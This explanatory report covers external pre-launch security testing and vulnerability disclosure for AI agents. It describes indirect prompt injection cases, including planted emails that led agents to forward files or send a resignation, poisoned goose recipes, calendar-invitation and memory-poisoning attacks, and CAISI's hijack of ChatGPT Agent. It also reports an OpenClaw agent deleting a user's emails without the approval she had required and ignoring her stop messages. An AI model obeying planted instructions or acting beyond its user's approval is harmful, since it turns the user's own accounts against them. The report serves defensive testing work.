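# External security testing of AI assistants before launch, and coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities in agent products

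## How content that an assistant reads can become an instruction

An AI agent, or assistant, is a product in which a language model reads content and takes actions for a user through software tools. Current agents read email, documents, calendars and web pages, and they use their users' accounts to send messages, edit files, accept meetings and fill in forms. Anyone who can place text where an agent will read it may be able to steer what the agent does next, without stealing a password or finding a bug in the code. Some makers therefore pay outside firms to attack their agents before launch (an external assessment), and independent researchers keep looking for flaws after launch and report them privately before publishing. Both practices come from conventional software security and fit agents imperfectly, because the weakness often lies in how a model handles text.

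A chatbot that only answers questions can do much less harm than an agent. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, defines an agent as a system that takes in material from its surroundings, keeps state from one turn to the next, plans and carries out sequences of actions, and changes its environment through tools or messages to other agents. Because an agent can change its environment, a misread email can become a security problem.

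### One request, step by step

Suppose a user types "summarise my inbox". The agent reaches the mailbox through a connector, an authorised link to a service such as a mailbox, calendar, file store or customer database. The software around the model, called the harness, first assembles a text for the model to read: the maker's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and the user's request.

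The model reads this and writes a tool call, a short structured request to fetch the unread messages. The harness runs the call and adds the result, perhaps forty emails, to the end of the text. The model then reads the whole text again and works out what comes next. It might fetch an attachment, look something up in the calendar, or write the summary and stop. The loop repeats until the model's output no longer contains a tool call, and the user normally sees only the final result.

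Most of these calls only read data. Some have a side effect, meaning a change outside the conversation, such as a sent message, a deleted file, a granted permission or a new scheduled task. The mailbox connector in this example can probably do both, since people who want summaries tend to want replies as well. Security testers call a place where content enters the agent a source, and a place where the agent can send data or change something a sink. A mailbox is both, because the agent can send messages from it and also reads messages that strangers send to it.

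One of the forty emails could be hostile. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's browser with a built-in agent, describes a hypothetical email that tells the agent to ignore the request and forward the user's tax documents to an outside address. The user has done nothing careless, but the documents would leave from the user's own account, with permissions the user had granted for other purposes.

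The same post includes a working version in which the attacker stole nothing and the only damage was an email the agent sent. OpenAI says an automated attacker it had trained to find such flaws planted an email with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed the instructions, and resigned on the user's behalf.

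Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which instructions hidden in content make an agent act against its user's intent. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work on hostile prompts had assumed that the attacker was the person typing them. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once an application retrieves outside material, the attacker needs no access to the application. They can plant text, wait for a user's request to retrieve it, and let the application's own tools carry out the action or send data back. The text could be on a web page that a search returns, in an email, hidden in an image, or in a snippet that the user unknowingly copies and pastes. The researchers demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing chat, which ran on GPT-4, and on test applications they built. They compared the situation to running untrusted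 code, because a model with tools can carry out instructions contained in the text it reads.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell a command from data

A language model receives the assembled text as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. The maker's instructions, the user's request and the forty emails are all in this same form, and the model uses them all in the same way, to predict what comes next. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), writes that generative models "combine the data and instruction channels".

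Databases once had a problem that looks much the same. Suppose a web form asks for a customer's name, and a careless program pastes whatever the visitor types into a command written in SQL, the language of database queries. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can get the database to run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with an empty slot and supplies the name separately, so the database engine determines what the command does before the name goes in. Even if the visitor types valid SQL, the database treats it as a name and doesn't run it.

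The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls that he coined "prompt injection" after SQL injection because both mix trusted and untrusted material. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the analogy can mislead developers into expecting an equivalent of the parameterised query, which language models do not have. His example is a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and nothing in the model ensures that the line is treated only as part of the CV. He suggests treating the model as a "confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can trick into using privileges the outsider lacks. The worst case is then whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.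 David C doubts that anyone will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

Developers of modern models use role tags to label text as the developer's instructions, the user's message, or output from a tool. They also train models to rank these roles, so that a tool's output can inform the answer but should not be treated as instructions. Why isn't this equivalent to a parameterised query, which keeps data separate from commands?

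A database engine enforces the separation between instructions and data on every input, whereas a model has only learned a tendency to respect the tags that mark it. The strength of that tendency has to be measured, and early results were poor. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) reported tests of nine models, none of which had a dedicated mechanism for separating the two. Neither rewriting the prompts nor further training produced a model that both kept instructions and data apart reliably and remained useful.

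Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how role tags affect models' internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from that activity which tag surrounded each passage. Because only the tags varied, the classifier could learn only their effect. The researchers then ran it on a short conversation about gardening and found that the style of the text had far more influence than the tags. With the correct tags, the classifier assigned the model's private reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with all tags removed and 85% when the whole conversation was wrapped in tags that marked it as the user's message.

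This matters because an outside attacker can control an email's style but not its tags. Ye and colleagues found that, across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the most.

The training does have some effect. In a separate test, the same team had agents summarise a web page that contained a planted command to upload a file of secrets. A plain imitation of a user's order succeeded in 0 to 2% of attempts on all models but one, where it succeeded in 26%. Text written in the style of a more trusted role succeeded in 56 to 70%. These results fit the view of Ye and colleagues that models have largely memorised what known attacks look like, without learning to track which text came from whom. The attack tests used OpenAI models no newer than GPT-5, so the percentages should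 not be applied to current products. But the gap between the two kinds of text suggests that tests relying on familiar attacks can underestimate how vulnerable a model is.

### Neighbouring problems

Indirect prompt injection is easy to confuse with three other things, and published work does not always distinguish them. Asking who wrote the hostile text and who is harmed helps to tell them apart.

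In direct prompt injection, the user tries to override the application developer's instructions, for instance to make a customer-service bot reveal its hidden prompt. In jailbreaking, the user targets the model's own safety rules to get an answer that the model should refuse. In indirect prompt injection, a third party writes the text that the assistant reads, and NIST observes that the victim is often the system's primary user.

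The boundary between jailbreaking and direct injection is disputed. Willison (2024) argues that prompt injection and jailbreaking are different things, and in *Adversarial Machine Learning* he objected when NIST's taxonomy classified one under the other. His concern is partly practical, since a developer who thinks "prompt injection" means tricking a chatbot into saying something embarrassing may decide that it is the model company's problem, and then connect the same model to customers' mailboxes.

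Agents can also do harm without an attacker. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval before acting. According to her post, which Willison (2026) reproduced, this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software replaces the earlier conversation with a shorter version to stay within the model's limits. The shorter version left out her instruction, and the agent began deleting emails. Messages from her phone telling it to stop had no effect, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it. The evidence is her account and a screenshot, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says that the agent "reportedly tried" to delete her emails.

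A hostile email could have caused the same deletions, but nobody planted anything in Yue's inbox, so there was no attack for a researcher to reproduce or a filter to catch. A confirmation step enforced outside the model would have helped in either case. An instruction telling the model to wait for confirmation can get lost, because it is only more text in the model's input.

### Three conditions for data theft

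Willison's 2025 essay gives the best-known rule of thumb for spotting a dangerous agent before anyone attacks it. An attacker can use an agent to steal data when the agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (any text or image an attacker could get in front of the model), and a way to communicate externally. Completely removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft, however readily the model follows an attacker's instructions.

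An inbox assistant that can send mail meets all three conditions through a single connector. For this case, *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, suggests that the assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, see only part of the inbox, or write only to approved recipients. Each restriction makes the assistant less useful. For example, people who want help with email usually want help with mail from strangers too.

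The outward channel is also hard to remove. An agent that cannot send messages can still leak data if it can request a web page, load an image or show the user a link, because a web address can carry stolen data to whoever runs the server. Willison notes that makers have usually responded to reports of such leaks by locking down the channel. They can do that only for combinations of tools they know about. Users can now mix tools from different suppliers through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. One tool may give the agent private data and another a way to send it out, in which case no single maker has assembled the dangerous combination.

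The rule is meant only to prevent theft, so it does not cover OpenAI's resignation letter, which involved no stolen data. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security company Sophos, Ross McKerchar describes a wider version, the Agents Rule of Two, under which an agent should have at most two of three abilities: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems, and changing things externally. This version covers the resignation letter, but it still permits an agent that reads strangers' text and edits a public wiki, which an outsider could use to vandalize the wiki. An assistant that can only read and report is not safe either, since NIST lists false summaries and suppressed sources among the results of indirect injection. For example, the planted email could tell the assistant to leave the bank's fraud warning out of the summary.

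### The parties and their vocabulary

Several organisations may be involved in producing one inbox summary. The model developer trains the model and tries to make it resist planted instructions. The product maker builds the assistant around the model and chooses which tools it can use and which actions need the user's approval. The connector provider runs the link to the mailbox and decides how finely to divide its permissions, for example whether a user can grant "read" without "send". One company can fill more than one of these roles, as OpenAI does with Atlas. The user decides what to connect, and the Frontier Model Forum points out that the potential damage grows with the permissions the user has granted. The Forum calls agent security a shared responsibility, which is fair, though sharing it also makes it easy for each party to blame another.

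Outside testers and independent researchers both look for the flaws. Outside testers work under contract to the product maker, usually with a fixed scope and a deadline, and report to the maker. Independent researchers have no contract, choose which released products to test, and depend on the maker to provide a way to report flaws and some assurance that it will not sue.

The vocabulary of this work comes from ordinary software security. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a particular system within an agreed scope and period. Red teaming is looser: testers play an adversary with a goal and try any route that might reach it. AI developers also use the term for almost any deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave. A bug bounty is a programme that pays outside researchers for valid reports within a stated scope. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means reporting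 a flaw privately to those who can fix it, then publishing it at an agreed time. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is a public catalogue number for one specific vulnerability, which security teams and scanners use to track it. A CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) score rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10, based on factors such as how an attacker reaches it, whether a user has to do something first, and how much harm follows. A security advisory is the maker's public notice of what was vulnerable, who is affected and what they should do.

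## What makes a test external, and what makes it pre-launch

A test by an outside firm is an external assessment only if the product's maker commissioned it, and firms also test products nobody hired them to test. *AI Security*, the security firm SRLabs' description of its services, includes one such case. SRLabs found a company's AI assistant on the open internet with a debugging mode switched on. This led the firm to administrator credentials, and then to the identity tokens the assistant held. SRLabs told the operator, which fixed the problem before SRLabs published.

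SRLabs' work was outside testing but not an external assessment, because the operator had not agreed on a scope or set a deadline, and SRLabs did not owe it a report. When a maker hires a firm, they agree on the scope, deadline and report in advance, and those terms largely determine what the test can show.

### What the maker and the firm agree on

The product's maker commissions the test and chooses the firm that runs it. For example, Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test its Comet browser, and Emergent hired Straiker to test its assistant Wingman.

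The tester and the client then agree on a scope. For an agent that a client has already built, SRLabs offers to test settings and credentials, the permission check on every tool, the separation between customers' data, the agent's memory, and whether an attacker could run up the client's computing bill. A client could buy only the prompt-injection testing, but SRLabs thinks this would be a poor choice. In the deployments it has tested, the easiest way in has been something ordinary, such as a service account with too many privileges, so it tests the model last. This is one firm's experience, and SRLabs says its published case doesn't show how common such flaws are.

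What testers can find depends heavily on their access. SRLabs works first as a plain user, then with the prompt structure and tool wiring, and finally with the architecture and code. A tester with only a user's view can try to get an email sent without approval, but a failed attempt doesn't show whether a control blocked the email or the model never tried to send it. A tester with the code can look for the control. Logs help too, because network monitoring shows what left the system, while a good harness log also records which tool the agent called and with which arguments.

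Public evidence suggests that engagements are usually measured in weeks. Trail of Bits' *AI/ML Security and Safety*, which describes the firm's services, lists two public assessments of AI software, one that took four person-weeks and one that took two. They covered an image-recognition system and a file format for storing models. Neither was an agent, so an assistant with a dozen connectors could well need more time.

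The rules of engagement define what testers may touch. *Threat Modeling a Connected Agent* (Pidathala, 2026) reports that, for Wingman, Straiker set up a controlled environment with two organisations, realistic company data and simulated outside attackers. Testers could then let an attack run to its end without exposing a real customer's mailbox. Firms also have rules about what counts as a finding. SRLabs reports a weakness only after confirming that an attacker can reach it and showing what the attacker would gain. It also tells the client what it ruled out, which is useful because a list of flaws alone doesn't show how much the testers examined.

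The client gets a report at the end. Trail of Bits promises a severity, a difficulty and an exploit scenario for every finding, runnable exploits so that the client's engineers can reproduce the problem, and a retest of the fixes. In its marketing, the firm says competitors provide exploits and retests only "sometimes". If that is right, a maker who wants a retest should put it in the contract.

Publication is the least clear part. Trail of Bits tells prospective clients "We publish everything" on a page that lists only two public AI assessments. The firm may mean general lessons and tools rather than clients' reports, and it doesn't explain who decides what to publish. It audited Comet in April 2025 and published its account, *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, in February 2026.

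### The maker's own red team

Five other kinds of testing are easy to mistake for an external assessment, and the closest is an attack by the maker's own staff. Block's *How We Red-Teamed Our Own AI Agent* describes one. Block, a payments company, had released an open-source agent called goose. Its security staff tried to use goose to compromise their colleagues, to find out how an attacker could do it.

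The team first sent calendar invitations from an outside account, with instructions hidden in invisible characters. If an employee asked goose about the day's meetings, goose would read the invitation and, if the attack worked, download and run a program. After about five days, no attempt had worked. Google limited the team to about 50 invitations a day, which the team had missed in testing because invitations within a company are exempt. Employees could also choose among many models, and an attack tuned to one might not work on another. Then an update to the calendar connector often made it fetch the wrong dates, so goose never saw the planted text.

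The attackers switched to "recipes", bundles of prompts and settings that goose users share. Goose added a recipe's text to its own standing instructions, where the text had more influence over the model. The attackers held a fake training session and walked the attendees through running a poisoned recipe. Requests reached the attackers' server, but a typo in the hidden instructions kept the program from running. Finally, the attackers contacted goose's developers, pretending to have found a bug. An employee ran the recipe while investigating, and this time the program ran. Block says its detection team quickly noticed and isolated the affected machine.

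Block then hid calendar invitations sent by unknown outsiders until the user acknowledged them, and changed goose to display a recipe's instructions and strip invisible characters.

Block's test was neither external nor pre-launch, because Block employees were testing a Block product after its release. An outside firm could have run the same campaign with permission, but the Block team could find out which connectors their colleagues used, start again twice after failing, and review the incident afterwards with the people who had detected it. The published account is hardly flattering to the company, which suggests that an inside team can be candid if its employer allows it.

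### Benchmarks, competitions and bounties

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests that anyone can run on many systems to compare their scores. In an external assessment, people design attacks for one product and revise the attacks that fail. If a benchmark's tests were changed this way for each system, the scores would no longer be comparable.

NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes public competitions in which people try to invent new attacks on models and defences. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, worked with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the company Gray Swan and several AI developers on a paper that uses data from one such competition to examine how robust leading models are. A maker can use the paper to choose which model to build on, but not to find out whether the approval step in its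 own mail connector works.

A bug bounty is open to strangers too, but it pays only for valid reports, whereas a contract pays for the testers' time whether or not they find anything. A maker can therefore ask a hired firm to work through the dull parts of a product and report the attacks that failed, which bounty hunters have little reason to do.

### Testing by a government institute

In July 2025 CAISI, a US government team, attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can browse websites and act on them for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), early access helped CAISI's experts understand the product's architecture before they attacked the released version. They found two new vulnerabilities that, in certain circumstances, could have let an attacker remotely control the computer systems available to the agent in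 that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

CAISI initially thought OpenAI's other protections made the two flaws impossible to exploit. It then got past those protections by combining the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time, though OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

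NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), a short government notice published thirteen days later, confirms that CAISI worked with both companies to identify security issues. It also credits CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements". It doesn't mention ChatGPT Agent by name, and it refers readers to the companies' own posts for details. There is therefore good evidence that the collaboration happened and led to fixes, but OpenAI is the only source for the two vulnerabilities, the 50% figure and the one-day fix.

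UK AISI had a different task and much deeper access. From May 2025, it tested whether users could get past OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and other products. This work is closer to jailbreaking than to indirect prompt injection. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the private reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that would have banned their accounts. The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic also gave US and UK government researchers access to its Claude systems at different stages of development.

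A public agency doesn't need repeat business from the maker, so it avoids one conflict of interest that a hired firm has. But it still depends on the maker for access. OpenAI describes its agreements with both institutes as voluntary, so a maker that dislikes the results could presumably stop cooperating.

### Cases near the boundary

Straiker's advertisement, *Red-Teaming Wingman Before a Single User Touched It*, quotes a manager at its client, Emergent, who says the testing made the product stronger "on day one". Straiker also says there that Wingman's defences "held up against each class" of attack it lists. Its technical post, by Pidathala, instead refers to eight proof-of-concept exploits and the controls that Emergent hardened. Both accounts could be true if the advertisement describes the product after the fixes, but someone who read only the advertisement would think little had gone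 wrong.

The test is still external because the testers worked for another company, but the public account of it may not be independent. Both companies gain from a story in which a careful maker hires a skilled tester and launches a safer product. A tester can also gain from a more alarming account. Straiker sells software that protects agents while they run, so it profits when readers conclude that agents are dangerous without such protection.

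Once outside users have connected real accounts to a product, even one in public beta, a stranger's email can reach real data, so a test that starts after that is not pre-launch in the sense that matters for security. Straiker says it tested Wingman before any user touched it. The public launch was on 15 April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Emergent launches Wingman* (2026), and Straiker published its accounts in June and July without saying when it did the testing. The claim is plausible, and the launch coverage doesn't contradict it, but the only evidence for it comes from Straiker and Emergent themselves.

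Companies also launch products in pieces. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the agent as a combination of an earlier research tool and Operator, a browser-controlling agent already released as a research preview. A test of the combined agent before July 2025 would have been pre-launch for the combination, even though outside users already had part of it.

The same reasoning applies to a launched product that gains a connector. If an agent has five connectors and each can serve as both source and sink, there are 25 routes by which content from one service could cause an action in the same service or another. A sixth connector brings the total to 36, and an earlier test can't have covered the 11 new routes. Swapping the model adds no routes but may change how the agent behaves on all of them. SRLabs repeats its model evaluations when a client changes model or version. The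 goose team's attack stopped working after an update to the calendar connector, and an update could just as easily make a previously failed attack work. It therefore makes more sense to describe a particular version as pre-launch tested than to apply the label to a product permanently.

Testing the model alone does not test the product built on it. The debugging mode that SRLabs found had nothing to do with a model, and CAISI's attack depended on two conventional software flaws as well as on hijacking the agent. Model testing would have missed the debugging mode and most of CAISI's attack. Such testing may well be external and pre-launch, and it is still useful to a maker choosing a model.

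### How often makers disclose outside testing

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available count. It covers 30 products chosen from 95 candidates. Of these, 12 are chat applications, 5 are browser agents and 13 are tools for building business agents. Each product had to act with limited oversight, handle general tasks, be open to the public and be usable without programming skills. It also needed either wide public interest or a prominent or highly valued developer. The team filled in 45 fields for each product using public information up to 31 December 2025, and did not attack or benchmark any products. Developers had four weeks to send corrections, and only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments.

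The team found no information on third-party testing for 23 of the 30 agents. It counts such testing as documented for three, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Far more of the agents, 18, had a bug bounty or another programme for reporting vulnerabilities.

The two testing figures leave four agents unaccounted for. Some are probably partial cases. HubSpot, for instance, names the firm that carried out a penetration test of its Breeze agents but gives no method or results. The entry for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lists a model's result on a prompt-injection benchmark as third-party testing, but that result would not qualify as an external assessment under the definition used here. Because the category is so broad, even the three documented cases may not all be commissioned tests of whole products.

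A blank entry doesn't mean that nobody tested the product. Staufer and colleagues write "None" when they have confirmed that something is absent and "None found" when they have found no public information. They found no third-party testing for Comet, but Trail of Bits had audited it eight months before their cut-off date and hadn't yet published the results. The Index was right about what Perplexity had disclosed, but its entry didn't show that Comet was untested. One example can't show how many other products with blank entries were tested privately. The sample also favours large and well-known developers, so the proportion among small start-ups could be different.

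### How far to rely on outside testers

The main argument for outside testers is that they don't share the assumptions of a product's designers. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent supports this. OpenAI was also doing its own security testing, but CAISI still found two flaws that OpenAI then had to fix. CAISI also kept testing after concluding that the flaws were useless. This is a single case, involving a government team with unusual expertise. OpenAI hasn't published a matching list of what its own staff caught, so the case can't show whether outsiders find more flaws or mainly different ones.

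Outsiders are also under less pressure to ship. A product manager whose bonus depends on a June launch has reasons to call a finding minor, and the hired tester doesn't share them. The manager's company is still the tester's client, though, and the tester would like to be hired again. I don't think this problem can be fully solved, but the testing firm also has a reputation to protect with other clients, and a runnable exploit is hard for either side to dismiss.

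A short test can mistake a failed attack for a successful defence. If Block had hired a firm for one week to try only the calendar attack, the firm could have reported that goose withstood it. The attack actually failed for reasons that included a limit on invitations and a faulty connector, neither of which was a defence against prompt injection. More access can partly make up for a short engagement, since testers who can read the code and logs spend less time guessing and can see why an attack failed. But some of their findings may be out of reach for a real attacker, as OpenAI says of several that UK AISI made with its special access.

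Even a thorough test covers only what existed at the time. Zenity Labs reported another flaw in Comet in October 2025, six months after the pre-launch audit, and Perplexity classified it as critical. OpenAI argues that continuing collaborations are worth more than one-off tests before deployment. A maker who can't afford a continuing collaboration can at least keep the exploits from the first test and rerun them after every change, though this only catches old problems that return.

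The client's control over scope is harder to get around. A maker can leave its weakest connector out of the contract, and the testers may never see it. A good firm will object or record the exclusion in its report, but that helps users only if the maker publishes the exclusion along with the favorable results.

Makers have a sound reason to hold some things back, because a published attack can harm users before a fix reaches them. Pidathala left out the attack text and internal session data for this reason. But an attacker would gain little from knowing the dates of a test, the version tested, the parts left out of scope, or the number of attacks that worked before and after the fixes, so a maker could publish all of these.

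## How testers attack a connected assistant from end to end

After the maker and the firm agree on a scope, the testers choose which attacks to try. An assistant with a dozen connectors gives strangers many ways to reach it and to cause harm, so testers usually begin by writing a threat model, which describes what the system contains, who might attack it, and how.

### The threat model

Trail of Bits (2025) calls its version of this process TRAIL, and later used it on Comet. The testers first list every component in scope. They draw a trust boundary wherever a security control stands between two components, or should stand there, so that the map includes places where the maker forgot a control. Components that share boundaries form a trust zone. For each connection between components, the testers ask who could misuse it. If the connection crosses a boundary, they write a threat scenario,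 a short account of how that person could exploit it, which remains a hypothesis until someone investigates it.

Trail of Bits divided Comet into two main zones: the user's own machine, with its browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which ran the chat and agent sessions. The assistant's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching the user's history carried data between the two. An attacker who could steer these tools could therefore move data between the zones without breaking into either one.

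An assistant with many connectors has more zones. Pidathala asks three questions about each connector. Can attacker-controlled content enter through it? Can the agent use it to disclose data or change something? Should data from this source flow to that destination, given what the user asked for?

Testers can mostly answer the first two from the list of tools and permissions. The third depends on the request. "Send Priya the notes from this morning's meeting" justifies sending data from the notes app to Priya's address, but not opening the customer database. "Get me ready for Thursday" is vaguer. It probably justifies reading the calendar, some documents and perhaps a customer record, but it doesn't justify sending anything. Testers should write down the answer before they run the attack. Otherwise they have to look at a strange result and decide whether the user might have wanted it.

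Many of the attacks that Straiker tried on Wingman used three connectors. The hostile content came in through one, the agent read private data from another, and it sent or wrote the data through a third. If any connector can fill any of these roles, five connectors give 125 possible routes and 18 give 5,832. Wingman had more than 18, so testing every route is impractical. Testers can reasonably start with the sources that any stranger can write to, the connectors that can send data outside the company, and the data that would do the most damage if it leaked. They then look for an ordinary request that would involve all three.

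### The test environment

In a two-organisation environment like the one Straiker built for Wingman, the victim and their colleagues belong to one company, and the attacker has accounts in the other. The second organisation makes setup harder, but it matters because many controls apply differently to insiders and outsiders, as Google's limit on calendar invitations did in Block's test. A hostile email has to pass the real spam filter, and a shared file shows an outside owner. Stolen data can also go to an outside mailbox that the testers can open.

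The test data has to be realistic in amount as well as in content. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a public competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant. In one version, the assistant read two emails, one of them hostile. In others, it read ten emails, or searched the mailbox for a topic and read the results. Teams attacking GPT-4o-mini, one of the two models in the competition, succeeded least often in the two-email version. The position of the hostile email also differed between versions, so the number of emails may not fully explain the result. Still, a tester who used only a nearly empty inbox could have overestimated that model's security.

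Testers can connect the assistant to real services or to imitations. Straiker says its integrations with Wingman were live. *Conartist* (2026), a study of attacks on OpenClaw, uses imitation websites and email services running on the researchers' own machine. Imitations are safer and easier to reset, but they only reproduce the behavior their programmer thought to include. An imitation calendar would not have had Google's invitation limit unless someone had known to add it. Testers can develop an attack on imitations and then confirm it on test accounts with the real provider.

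The user's request must contain nothing hostile. Pidathala's examples include checking an inbox, reviewing newly shared documents, preparing for a meeting, and handling overdue work before time off. If the tester types "follow the steps in this document", the user has arguably authorised the steps, and the tester learns little about prompt injection.

The request must also give the agent a reason to read the planted text. One task in WASP, a public benchmark of attacks on web agents, failed to do this. The user asked the agent to post a predetermined comment on a software issue, and the attack was in the issue's description. The agent could post the comment without reading the description, so it could look resistant to an attack it had never read. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) replaced the task with one in which the correct comment depended on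 whether the description mentioned critical data loss.

Testers disguise hostile content as ordinary work. OpenAI says in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, and Straiker's attacks resembled audit checklists, marketing handoffs and requests to tidy up customer records. Testers also have to vary their technique, because a large collection of working attacks may be one attack repeated, as Zorz warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026).

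Testers may use the product's code and settings to find a promising route, but they should attack only through places an outsider could reach. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), another study of OpenClaw-style agents, applies this rule to its simulated attacker, who can plant emails, web pages, files and add-on skills but cannot message the agent as its user.

### Email, documents, invitations and web pages

Anyone who knows a user's email address can send them a message and choose its subject, body and attachments. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) reports attacks on Google's Gemini assistants that needed only simple prompts in the subject of an email or invitation. The agent reads the message when the user asks about recent mail or when a search returns it. Some contestants in *LLMail-Inject* wrote their subject lines to make the search more likely to return their email.

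The harms to test include forwarding private mail, writing to someone in the user's name, and deleting or hiding messages. The best evidence of theft is a private figure from the victim's inbox turning up in the attacker's test mailbox. If nothing turns up, the data may still have left another way, such as in an image's address, so testers also check the network log. For the other harms, they compare the victim's folders, sent mail and mail rules before and after the run.

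A shared document gives an outsider more options. They control the title, the text and often the comments, and they can usually edit the file after the user has accepted it. They can also keep the document itself harmless and link to a page that contains the hostile instructions. Pidathala calls this "multi-hop trust laundering", because a filter that inspects only the document finds nothing wrong. To test for it, testers host the linked page themselves. Their server log shows whether the agent fetched the page, and the agent's own log shows whether the agent still treated the page as coming from an outsider.

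The agent reads a document when the user asks about files or a task calls for one. Nassi and colleagues rate questions about recent documents as a less common trigger than questions about recent emails or upcoming meetings, so an attack hidden in a document may take longer to trigger. Besides testing for theft, testers try to make the agent give an outsider access to a folder, since that access would last after the conversation ends. They check the folder's list of permitted users to see whether the attempt worked.

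An outsider who sends a calendar invitation writes its title and description, and some products show the event to the agent before the user has accepted it. The agent reads it when the user asks about the day's meetings, so an invitation to a weekly meeting could reach the agent every week. Nassi and colleagues tested for deleted events and for effects outside the calendar, such as opening the windows in the user's home, switching on the boiler, and streaming video of the user. Google has since added defences, so their attacks may no longer work. The range of harms still shows that testers can't check only the service where the attack began. For example, they need the window controller's log to find out whether a window opened.

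An attacker can write everything on their own website, but the agent needs a reason to visit it. On someone else's site, they may control only a comment, a review or an advertisement. *Heads of Security* (2026) points out that neither users nor attackers can change most elements of WASP's pages, such as the button for posting a comment. A test that lets the attacker rewrite a whole page on a trusted site will make the agent seem more vulnerable than it is.

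An agent may read a page because the user asked for a summary or because it followed a link. A browser agent can also use sites where the user is already logged in, so testers check whether a hostile page can make the agent read the user's webmail and send what it finds to the attacker's server. They look in the server's log for what arrived and search the addresses the browser requested for stolen text. Trail of Bits has tested agentic browsers for the spread of false information and for leaks from one site to another.

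### Scheduled tasks

An outsider normally can't write to an agent's scheduler, but they can write content that leads the agent to create or change a task, or content that an existing task will read later. These two attacks need separate tests.

Some scheduled tasks are simple enough to check once, when the user creates them. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a personal agent system that can send a reminder with a fixed message, time and destination without calling a model, so everything the reminder will do is visible at creation. The system can also start a full agent run at a set time. If a user schedules a summary of new supplier emails every Monday, even a careful check at creation can't examine the emails the agent will read, because they don't exist yet.

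In the creation test, the testers combine an ordinary request with hostile content, then inspect the task list. A new task, a changed recipient or a more frequent schedule that the user didn't ask for is a side effect, even if nothing has run. In the second test, the user creates a legitimate task, and the testers then plant hostile content, let the task run, and check what it did. The model may also differ between the two tests. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), OpenClaw's precisely timed jobs can run outside the main conversation, use a different model, and deliver their results to a chosen channel.

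A delayed attack can also work through memory, and testers then have to show that the memory caused the harm. *ZoneClaw* (2026) does this with two tasks. Hostile content reaches OpenClaw during the first, and the researchers save the agent's workspace files. They then start the second task with those files in a fresh container, using a new process and none of the earlier conversation. If the agent misbehaves, the influence must have come through the saved files rather than the earlier conversation.

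Some background runs are hard for a user to notice. OpenClaw's "heartbeat" wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default to check for anything that needs attention. In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a January 2026 version in which these runs shared a session with the user's conversation but did not appear in the chat window. In their example, an email recommends a particular version of some software. The agent reads the email in the background, and days later installs that version when the user asks for the software. The email contains no hidden command, so testers who checked only whether the agent obeyed such commands would miss the problem. They would need to compare the agent's memory before and after the heartbeat, and compare its later choice with that of an agent that never read the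 email.

### Scoring what happened

The agent's reply to the user is weak evidence of what the agent did. An agent can send an email and then produce a normal summary, or say it sent an email that was never sent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a competition that required contestants to conceal their attacks from the user, so an innocent-looking reply was part of the goal. A model can also write text that looks like a tool call without the harness running any tool. *Heads of Security*, which scored an email assistant, had to allow for correct summaries that appeared inside invented tool calls.

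Testers therefore score side effects by inspecting the tool calls and their arguments, the approvals, the data that left the system, and the final state of each account. It also helps to record which of four stages each attack reached.

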